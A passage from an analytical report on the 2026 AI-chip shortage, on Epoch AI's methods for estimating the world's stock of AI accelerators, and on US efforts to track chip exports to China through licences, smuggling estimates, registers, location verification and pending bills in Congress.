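Professional forecasters also missed the shortage. In autumn 2025 WSTS expected chip sales of nearly 1 trillion dollars in 2026. Sales passed 1 trillion in the first eight months of the year (Evertiq's *Global chip sales top $1 trillion in first eight months of 2026* (2026)), and WSTS now expects 1.8 trillion for the full year. EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026) reports that this is about 290 billion above the spring forecast. WSTS's autumn forecast was about 45 per cent below its current one, while the forecasts that Stiftung Neue Verantwortung examined had an average error of 6 per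 cent. This supports the think tank's doubts about predicting demand, though officials could have noticed that a price had doubled without any forecast.

Large buyers acted on prices. In November 2025 the PC maker Lenovo said it was holding about 50 per cent more components than usual. Others signed long-term contracts, which covered close to half of all memory capacity by September 2026, according to Aasholm. Governments reacted later, if at all. SEMI's letter warning the US Treasury against intervention is dated 1 July 2026, seven months after the first strong export figure from South Korea. Earlier action could not have produced new fabs in time, but a public hospital or a small server maker could have ordered in October 2025, before the larger buyers had reserved so much of the supply.

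Prices will not always give such a clear early signal. As with gallium, a few anxious buyers can move a spot price, and DRAM prices have risen sharply before without a shortage on this scale. It would be sensible to investigate when the price moves, but to wait for export or order-book data to confirm a shortage before spending public money.

### Stocks, customers and causes

South Korea's chip exports broke records throughout the shortage. An alert triggered by falling exports would not have gone off, because higher chip prices raised the export value even when buyers received fewer chips than they had ordered.

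Export figures also don't show where the chips went next. When prices are rising, customers buy ahead, so chips exported in a record month may go into warehouses instead of servers. Customers with full warehouses can later stop ordering abruptly, and without data on stocks, an official could mistake that pause for a collapse in demand for AI.

TSMC's monthly revenue is a single total for all its customers. Analysts credited both AI chips and smartphone orders for September's strong result (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC posts record quarterly revenue, highest-ever September sales* (2026)), and 黃 gives the same two reasons for October, when Apple was stocking up on new iPhones. If the total fell by 15 per cent one February, the cause might be the Lunar New Year holiday, the end of the iPhone season or an earthquake. The total alone would not show which, though comparing it with earlier years would help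 to rule out the first two, which happen every year.

SEMI began a quarterly survey in late 2026 that covers some of the missing data. SEMI's *supply chain management survey* (2026) describes it as a short set of questions on lead times, supply agreements and inventory. Companies that answer receive the combined, anonymous results, which gives them a reason to take part. The EU's 2022 draft gave companies no such reason. The SEMI survey is close to the short repeat questionnaire that the Commerce Department could have sent after its 2021 survey.

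The survey closed on 20 November. Respondents could see the results on 24 November, and the main ones became public on 3 December. Among suppliers of parts and components, 89 per cent reported longer lead times and 85 per cent larger order backlogs, according to the SEMI release carried by Targeted News Service. These percentages measure how widespread delays are, but not how much lead times have grown. If every supplier's lead time rose from ten weeks to eleven, 100 per cent would report longer lead times.

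The finding was not new, either. SEMI drew particular attention to circuit boards, and the Global Electronics Association's *Growing Shortages Across the PCB Supply Chain Threaten the Next Wave* (2026) had warned about them on 18 November. Wang (2026), in *AI demand strains PCB supply chains, lead times stretch past 20 weeks*, had reported the delays on 5 June, almost six months before SEMI's release. SEMI's survey has no earlier editions to compare with, so its value will depend on the next few. Newspapers can report longer lead times only when somebody complains, but SEMI will be able to show whether they are still lengthening if the same companies keep answering.

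## Estimating how many AI chips exist

Nobody publishes an official count of AI accelerators, and no law requires companies to report one. The earliest available figures are sums of money. Nvidia's accounts give its revenue from computing hardware but not the number of chips, and most of the chips that Google and Amazon design go into their own data centres. Customs codes group accelerators with other goods, and the Commerce Department's surveys covered mainly older chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power unless sellers have to identify their customers, and expresses the hope that the government keeps a credible estimate in secret.

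When the *New York Times* wanted to measure the world's computing capacity, it relied on outside researchers such as SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Epoch AI publishes its data and much of its code, so anyone can check how it reached a number. It relies heavily on the free parts of analysts' research and warns that its own work does not replace paid research.

### One unit for different chips

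Adding up chips of different power needs a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024:

*C* = Σ *n*ᵢ × (*o*ᵢ / *o*_H100)

where *n*ᵢ is the number of chips of model *i* and *o*ᵢ the most 8-bit operations that one of them can perform in a second. For the H100 that is 1,979 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e, and the Siyuan 590 from the Chinese designer Cambricon as 0.26.

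These figures come from specification sheets and ignore memory and the speed of connections between chips, which matter a great deal when a finished model answers users. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Epoch AI acknowledges that the unit is most accurate for training.

By the end of 2025, the companies that Epoch AI tracks had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e), more than half of them in 2025. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, sales in the last quarter were about 4.5 million H100e: 2.96 million from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei. Epoch AI thinks the designers it leaves out account for less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

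The first edition of Epoch AI's database, released on 8 January 2026, gave a total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). Epoch AI now puts sales up to September 2025 at about 16 million, so the January figure was probably about 4 million below the actual total when it was published.

Josh You reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales have kept to that rate since the end of 2025, companies sold another 22 million H100e in the first three quarters of 2026, and the total passed 40 million by the end of September. These are extrapolations from Epoch AI's figures and could easily be off by several million.

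### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia sells about two-thirds of the computing power in these totals, so its figures matter most. The method divides revenue by price, separately for each model:

*n*ᵢ = *R* × *h* × *s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ

*R* is Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data-centre computing, *h* is the share of that revenue from hardware, *s*ᵢ is the share of hardware revenue from model *i*, and *p*ᵢ is that model's average price.

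The quarter to April 2025 is a good example because Nvidia disclosed a lot about its sales mix. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* gives computing revenue of 33.8 billion dollars for the following quarter, 1 per cent less than in the April quarter, so *R* is about 34.1 billion. Software and cloud services bring in a few per cent of that, and subtracting 3 per cent leaves 33.1 billion dollars for hardware.

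Nvidia was then moving from its Hopper generation of chips (the H100 and H200) to Blackwell. It said Blackwell made up nearly 70 per cent of computing revenue, or about 23.2 billion dollars. It also disclosed sales of 4.6 billion dollars for the H20, a weakened Hopper chip for China. That leaves 5.3 billion dollars for the H100 and H200.

Prices are the weakest part of the estimate, because Nvidia has no public price list and large buyers negotiate. For Blackwell, Epoch AI started from analysts' estimates that a rack of 72 chips costs 2.6 million to 3.5 million dollars, or 36,000 to 49,000 dollars a chip. It then lowered these figures because the rack price includes networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately, and some server parts that other companies supply.

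| Model | Revenue | Price range | Chips, with range | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 (Blackwell) | $23.2 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 620,000 (550,000–700,000) | 1,550,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.3 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 210,000 (180,000–240,000) | 210,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $10,000–13,000 | 400,000 (350,000–460,000) | 60,000 |

The central count in each row uses the geometric mean of the two prices. The last column counts a B200 as 2.5 H100e and an H20 as 0.15. The quarter's total is about 1.2 million chips, or 1.8 million H100e. H20s make up a third of the chips but 3 per cent of the computing power, so a plain count of chips sold to China would greatly exaggerate the computing power its buyers received.

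The total would be 1.6 million H100e if every price were at the top of its range and 2.1 million if every price were at the bottom. The prices are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a price for each chip model at random from its range, works out the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The published interval covers the middle 90 per cent of the results.

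The simulation would hardly narrow the range for this quarter, because Blackwell makes up 85 per cent of the total and errors in the other two prices are too small to offset an error in Blackwell's price. The revenue split matters less than the prices, since moving 3 per cent of hardware revenue from Blackwell to the H100 and H200 would lower the total by under 2 per cent.

This example varies only the prices. Epoch AI also allows for errors in other inputs, and most of its intervals are wider, with the upper end about twice the lower (Epoch AI). Adding quarters together doesn't necessarily cancel out the errors, because if the assumed price of a B200 is too high in one quarter, it is probably too high in the next.

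### A test against Nvidia's own figures

The best check on the method so far is a set of sales figures that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in October 2025. He put sales outside China at 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwells. He counted each Blackwell as two because it contains two large dies, so the comparable figure is 3 million Blackwells.

| Sales outside China through October 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate | Nvidia's figure | Difference |
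|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

The two errors partly cancel, so the total looks more accurate than it is. They cancel less when chips are counted by computing power, because a Blackwell has about two and a half times as much as an H100. The estimate of total computing power is about 7 per cent too low.

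Rounding may explain the Hopper gap. Huang also said the Hopper chips brought in 100 billion dollars, or 25,000 dollars each, but Epoch AI calculates Hopper revenue of about 126 billion. Some of the revenue difference may come from complete servers, from software, or from the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip that Epoch AI does not count separately. One analyst expected L40 sales of 2 to 3 billion dollars in 2023, so the L40 can't account for much of it.

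Rounding is a poor explanation for the Blackwell gap, because 2.54 million chips contain only about 5 million dies and Huang said 6 million, or 3 million chips. Epoch AI may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, but reassigning the revenue from the 300,000 surplus Hoppers would add only about 210,000 Blackwells, less than half the shortfall. Epoch AI's prices may also be too high. At its central prices, 2.54 million Blackwells cost about 100 billion dollars. If 3 million chips sold for that total, the average price was around 33,000 dollars, which is at the bottom of the range for the B200 and below the range for the more expensive B300. Sales of cheaper Blackwell versions could have pulled the average down.

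The Hopper result is also a weaker test of the method, because Epoch AI adjusted its assumptions to match Nvidia's disclosure. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a bug that had made its code use higher prices than intended. The corrected code gave a higher estimate of H100s and H200s than Nvidia said it had sold, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the total back close to its original figure. That was a reasonable use of good evidence, but the 15 per cent error for Blackwell is a better guide to the method's accuracy when its assumptions have not been adjusted to match a disclosure.

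### Google, Amazon and Huawei

For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI has to estimate the revenue as well as the prices. Google buys them from the chip company Broadcom, which reported about 20 billion dollars of revenue from AI chips and networking in 2025. Roughly 65 per cent of that came from custom accelerators, and analysts' estimates suggest that Google accounted for about 90 per cent of the accelerator revenue, or 12 billion dollars.

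The price comes from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin *m*:

price = cost / (1 − *m*)

A TPUv7 that costs 5,000 dollars to make would sell for 12,500 at a margin of 60 per cent and 10,000 at 50 per cent. The mix of models matters even more. Twelve billion dollars would buy a million TPUv7s at Epoch AI's median price, or 2.9 million of the simpler v6e. When Epoch AI revised its mix and margins in January 2026 after talking to experts, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5 per cent and its estimate of their computing power rose by 36 per cent.

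TPUs have since become a larger part of the total. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, with computing power equal to 2 million H100e, twice that of the previous quarter, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Broadcom's revenue has also become harder to divide, because the company now supplies TPUs for Anthropic and is increasing deliveries of custom chips to OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

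Amazon is the clearest example of how far an estimate can go wrong. Epoch AI first estimated the number of Trainium2 chips from two large data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. It put about a million chips there, guessed what share of all Trainium2s they represented, and arrived at a total of 2.5 million. On 5 February 2026 Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed", so the first estimate was 1.8 times Amazon's figure. A more careful version of the same model gives 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The two sites could still have held a million chips, and the mistake was probably in extrapolating from them to the whole fleet.

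For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside estimates of Ascend chip numbers. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 chips and the investment bank Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000. Epoch AI chose 800,000, equivalent to 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. It suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely in China, without foreign dies or memory. That may be right, but the interval is too narrow to cover the possibility that it is wrong, because 200,000 Ascends would come to at most about 160,000 H100e.

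Cambricon is much smaller than Huawei but provides better data. Its 2025 annual report lists 117,436 chips sold, and Epoch AI only had to subtract the cheap ones meant for small devices to estimate that about 110,000 were accelerators.

*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a national total for China of 788 exaFLOPS (788 billion billion operations a second) at 16-bit precision by June 2025. An H100 performs about half as many 16-bit operations as 8-bit ones, so this is about 800,000 H100e. The research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaFLOPS by the end of the year, or about 1.05 million H100e.

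Epoch AI's figures for China at the end of 2025 add up to about 1.15 million H100 equivalents (H100e): 400,000 from official Nvidia sales, 710,000 from Huawei and 35,000 from Cambricon. The agreement with the national total is encouraging but may be partly luck, since that total may cover different chips. The estimates for smuggled chips are much less certain. Epoch AI puts them at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e over 2024 and 2025, which means China's total could be between 1.45 and 2.75 million.

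### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI also estimates that five large American technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

For Nvidia chips, the estimate starts from the company's statements that its largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts' reports help to divide that half. Large customers also pay less per chip, so a given share of revenue buys them a larger share of the chips. If they make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, their chip count rises by a factor of

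(1 − *h* × *d*) / (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50 per cent and *d* at 10 per cent, the factor is 1.06.

Company investment figures provide a rough check on the result. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment while Meta was spending more on AI. Epoch AI therefore assumed a higher share for 2025, about 13 per cent.

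Estimates of how many chips each owner has cannot confirm the world total, because they start from it. An independent test is possible only when a company publishes its own chip counts. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, disclosed that it had 250,000 of them and 360 megawatts of power at the end of 2024. Including servers and other equipment, the chips it added that year used 1,472 watts each, about 1% more than the 1,454 watts Epoch AI had calculated from the hardware specifications.

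For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed a power figure but not a chip count, and Epoch AI converted the power into about 497,000 chips. Renting them out at typical prices, with 80 per cent in use, would have earned 4.93 billion dollars, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of 5.1 billion. This is good evidence for the conversion from power to chips, but CoreWeave owns only about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity.

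### Memory, packaging and unsold chips

Epoch AI also checks its chip counts against component supply. It multiplies the number of chips by the wafers, packaging and HBM each one needs, then compares the totals with what suppliers could deliver. If the chips needed more HBM than the three memory makers sold, either the chip count would be too high or the supply figure too low.

Component supply sets a ceiling on the number of chips, and this ceiling is partly independent of Nvidia's accounts because the supply figures come from other companies. Epoch AI estimates the size of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by dividing a supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. For instance, if a supplier has revenue of 2 billion dollars and a fifth of the market, the whole market is worth 10 billion. By this method, the market grew 4.5 times, from 2.5 billion dollars in the first quarter of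 2024 to 11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Computing power that grows 2.5 times a year would have grown about five times over the same period. The two rates are close enough that a large error in the trend is unlikely, although HBM prices and the amount of memory in each chip also changed.

The check works less well for the absolute number of chips, because TSMC's packaging capacity and wafer output are also estimates. For Huawei, which has trouble getting HBM, memory supply sets a tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei.

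Component data also point to chips that exist but aren't in the sales totals. Nvidia held 8.8 billion dollars of finished goods in January 2026. If three-quarters of that was AI chips, and each cost 6,400 dollars to make (Epoch AI's estimate for a B200), the company had about a million finished accelerators. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably meant for Chinese buyers.

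### Counting from satellite images

Data centres are hard to hide, so Epoch AI also estimates computing power site by site. Satellite images show the cooling equipment on and around a building. The amount of cooling indicates how much heat the building can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use. Dividing that power by the power each chip needs gives an estimate of the number of chips. Company statements and the supply of each chip model help confirm the estimate.

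In November 2026 Epoch AI applied this to Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and a computing capacity of 81,000 H100e. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, that capacity is about 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This implies that Colossus 2 has a capacity of about 1.2 million H100e.

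Power alone would have given a misleading estimate for Horinger. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, which uses newer Nvidia chips, has about 864 H100e per megawatt, while Horinger, which uses Ascends, has 476. Applying the Abilene ratio to Horinger would have given 147,000 H100e, about 80 per cent too many. Estimates based on power therefore also require knowing which chips are inside, which satellite images cannot show.

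Site estimates count chips that are running, while sales figures count chips that a designer has delivered, often to a server maker first. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation if installation takes one quarter, but only 12 million if it takes two. The delay may be getting shorter. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave needed a full quarter to install chips in early 2025 but only about five weeks by the end of the year, because leaving billions of dollars' worth of chips idle is expensive.

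### Chips and training runs

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train its Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This does not imply that estimates of the number of chips are also too high, because training compute is the total number of operations in one training run, while the chip stock determines how many operations the world could perform each second.

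An H100 running at 40 per cent of its maximum 8-bit speed would take about 1.5 million days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could do it in about 15 days. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take less than two hours if they could be linked together. But most chips do other work, such as answering users and running experiments, so the total is a very poor guide to the size of any one training run.

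The two kinds of estimate can still share an error. For example, Anthropic is the largest user of Trainium2, and anyone who used the number of those chips to estimate Claude's training compute before Epoch AI's correction would have started with nearly twice as many chips as Amazon had.

### Which questions the estimates can answer

The estimates appear more slowly than monthly revenue releases. Josh You's growth figure, published on 29 October 2026, used Nvidia's accounts for a quarter that had ended in July, about three months earlier, so the oldest sales were half a year old. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not yet recorded any Rubin sales. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, quarterly sales would have risen by about 40 per cent between the middle of that quarter and publication. Corrections add further delay. Epoch AI changed its Trainium2 figure on 23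 March 2026, 46 days after Amazon's disclosure.

Estimates with errors of this size can still be used to compare countries. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Even if the American figure were one and a half times too high and the Chinese figure too low by the same factor, the United States would still have received about three times as much as China.

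The same is true of some decisions about exports. The Council on Foreign Relations considered what would happen if the United States sold China three million H200s in 2026. Each counts as roughly one H100e, so the sale would more than double the stock China had at the end of 2025, even if the highest estimate of smuggling is correct. The Council also claims that China could not produce as much itself until 2028 or 2029, but this is less certain because it depends on forecasts of Huawei's output.

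The estimates are too rough to detect diversion. A hundred thousand missing H100s would be half a per cent of the total sold by the end of 2025, far less than the error in Nvidia's figures alone. The estimates are also poor at showing turning points. Bogaart and colleagues report some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Rubin. An inspector would also need the seller's records to tell whether a company had exceeded a numerical limit set by an export-licence condition.

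Better estimates would mostly require companies to disclose more. One sentence from Amazon corrected an error of 1.1 million chips that months of modelling had not fixed. Nvidia might object to publishing its sales by model, because anyone could then work out its average prices by dividing revenue by units. A government could avoid that problem by collecting the numbers in confidence and publishing only a total in H100 equivalents. Few companies design AI chips, so the survey would be much smaller than the one the Commerce Department sent to chip makers and users in 2021.

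## Tracking where AI chips go

Even an exact count of the world's AI chips would not show who bought a particular chip, where it is now or who uses it, and the buyer, the chip and the user can all be in different countries. In August 2026 China approved its first imports of Nvidia's H200, for ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of the chips covered by each company's American licence had to stay outside the mainland. Those chips would belong to Chinese companies but be kept abroad, and people anywhere could use them over the internet.

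| Record | Who bought the chip | Where it is now | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | The approved buyer | Only the intended destination | Remote users, if the applicant lists them |
| Seller's records | The first buyer, often a server maker | Only the delivery address | Not recorded |
| Customs entry | The importer, rarely made public | Only the country it entered | Not recorded |
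| Data-centre inventory | Usually the owner | The building, on the day of the count | Only with the operator's customer accounts |

In May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A rule of 19 November extended the controls to remote use. Any data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies "significant" computing power, wherever it is located, now needs a licence for its advanced chips, and existing operators have 90 days to get one.

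Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. No customs office could tell whether a data centre has crossed it. The operator would have to know its customers, their parent companies, and how much computing power each one uses.

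### The conditions for selling H200s to China

Until January 2026 BIS normally refused licences to sell H200s to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with a case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. To qualify, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from chips of a similar or more advanced generation for American users.

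The rule also caps exports of each model:

*n*(China) ≤ ½ × *n*(US)

where *n*(China) is the number of chips of that model exported to China and Macau, and *n*(US) the number shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from the model's launch to the date of the application. (The rule compares total processing performance, but within one model that comes to the same thing.)

An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The exporter must also describe the buyer's security and list any remote users from China and six other countries. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the chips enter the United States before they go to China and incur a 25 per cent tariff on entry. Customs officers therefore record them twice, but under codes that also cover other goods.

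BIS estimated that the rule would bring 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork, or 17 minutes per application. The estimate probably covers only the form itself, since establishing what the world's foundries would otherwise have made would take longer than 17 minutes.

### Approvals and deliveries

Licence records are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish some of them. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives the period as December 2025 to May 2026.

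The tables are dated 11 May, so they were 192 days old when the committee released them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that they mark the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". Information on deliveries came from officials' statements. In February a Commerce official said that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that "very few" had gone, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

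Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $22,000 to $30,000 each, the price range used earlier for H100s and H200s, that is 80,000 to 110,000 chips. These sales would add less than a tenth to the 1.15 million H100e estimated for China at the end of 2025, whereas counting the approvals as deliveries would have added about three-quarters.

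Some of the approved chips may never have been deliverable under the cap. The published tables list at least 300,000 AMD chips. If these are MI325Xs, the rule's example of an AMD chip, AMD would first have to ship 600,000 to American customers. That is equivalent to nearly 800,000 H100s, about three and a half times AMD's worldwide sales of all models in the last quarter of 2025. Either the licences allow more than the cap does, or some cover other chips.

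A licence also shows only whom officials approved. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the Commerce Department had cleared a Beijing company with empty offices to assemble H200 servers. Thorough checks take time, but three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

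The policy currently allows Nvidia to sell Hopper products to China under licence. On 17 November, however, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no plans to resume (Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). She did not explain why.

### Would the exports take capacity from American customers?

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists this condition as one use for its estimates of logic wafers, packaging and HBM. But those estimates end at the close of 2025, two weeks before the rule took effect. The table below applies the same approach to the 879,000 approved chips, treating them all as H200s.

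| Component | Needed for 879,000 H200s | Share of one quarter's supply, late 2025 | Who has exact figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 17,000 | 4% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output | TSMC |
| Packaging wafers | 33,000 | 14–17% of TSMC's capacity | TSMC |
| HBM | 5.3 million stacks | 11–17% of HBM revenue | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron |

The calculation assumes 52 working dies per logic wafer, 27 chips per packaging wafer and a memory price of 10 to 15 dollars a gigabyte. An H200 has six stacks of HBM, totalling 141 gigabytes. The share for logic is, if anything, too high, because the H200 is made on an older process and the 3-nanometre output excludes wafers from that process.

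Making the H200s would strain the supply of memory, but hardly that of logic chips. HBM was already the tightest constraint by the end of 2025, and each B200 needs eight stacks of the same kind of memory that the H200 uses. The HBM in 879,000 H200s would have been enough for about 660,000 B200s, which together have nearly twice the computing power of those H200s. If Nvidia had to make all the H200s from scratch while American customers were waiting for B200s, it would be hard to argue that the exports caused no delays.

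The rule fits this problem poorly. BIS announced that applicants must show no reduction in the "global semiconductor production capacity" available to American customers, but the rule itself refers to foundry capacity, and HBM does not come from foundries. A memory shortage would therefore count mainly through the condition about delayed orders.

Nvidia might also have had the chips in stock already. It reportedly held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, and selling those would use no new wafers, packaging or memory. BIS would then need to know whether any American customer wanted them. The order book and delivery times of Nvidia, which is the applicant, would show that better than any estimate of world capacity. BIS promises to check the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate". It can legally demand records from American companies, but TSMC and the two largest HBM makers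 are foreign.

### How many chips have been diverted?

Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, a more than fivefold range. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is about a million chips at the 1,454 watts per chip that Epoch AI calculated for CoreWeave's Nvidia chips, or 1.3 million H100e at the ratio of power to H100e in OpenAI's newer data centre in Abilene. Both results fall within Epoch AI's range, but Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's estimates may cover different periods, and outsiders cannot easily check SemiAnalysis's data.

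Criminal cases provide more detail but cover fewer chips. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. If the allegations are true, that sum would have paid for 60,000 to 110,000 chips, or fewer if it included complete servers.

To get from cases to a total, an analyst has to guess what share of diverted chips investigators find:

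total = *D* / *c*

where *D* is the number of chips in known cases and *c* the share detected. If known cases covered 80,000 chips and investigators had found a quarter of all diverted chips, the total would be 320,000. If they had found a twentieth, it would be 1.6 million. More prosecutions would not necessarily narrow the range, because they could mean more smuggling or better detection.

Subtracting one estimate from another is an unreliable way to count missing chips. Suppose analysts estimate that a country imported 500,000 chips and that its data centres hold 450,000, with an error of 10 per cent in each figure. The difference is 50,000 chips, but if the errors are independent, its margin of error is about 67,000, so the true number of missing chips could be zero.

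These figures are good enough to show that diversion is a serious problem, and Congress has treated it as one. But they cannot show whether a new rule has reduced diversion unless the drop is very large.

### Registers, inspections and location signals

A register would follow individual chips instead of estimating totals. Each chip would enter it at the factory under a serial number, and each new holder would confirm receipt until the chip reached a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* proposes documented custody of this kind. The number of chips unaccounted for at any time would be

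*U* = *M* − *A* − *S*

where *M* is the number made, *A* the number that inspectors or owners have confirmed in place, and *S* the number that owners have provably scrapped. Small errors would still matter. If the register covered 20 million chips and half a per cent of the entries were wrong, 100,000 chips could appear to be missing because of clerical mistakes.

Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If a share *f* of the chips on a site's list is missing and they look for *n* listed chips at random, the probability that they notice is

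1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the chips were missing, a check of 300 would reveal the problem 95 per cent of the time. But the inspectors must choose which chips to check, and the site must not have time to prepare.

Chips could also report their own location, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the servers would time the replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that takes *t* seconds for the round trip must come from within

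*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is now the speed of light. A reply that reaches Singapore in 10 milliseconds comes from at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves little, because networks also cause delays. The method depends on a secret key inside each chip, and Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem.

### The bills in Congress

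Congress may soon require some of this tracking. On 8 December 2026 the House published the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which includes the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to final votes in both chambers (Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026)). Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days.

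The Chip Security Act would create location records. The version that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism could be a location signal or a periodic audit of the buyer's site. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the House bill, Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and end user.

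The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block an export licence by joint resolution, according to Forkast. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. A fourth bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward people who report export violations. The Senate passed it in May (Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025)).

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she is not a legal expert, criticizes the act for not requiring periodic audits to be unannounced and says a year is too long to wait. Her point about audits is sound, since a random sample is much less useful if the site knows the date in advance. The year is only a maximum, so Commerce could act sooner.

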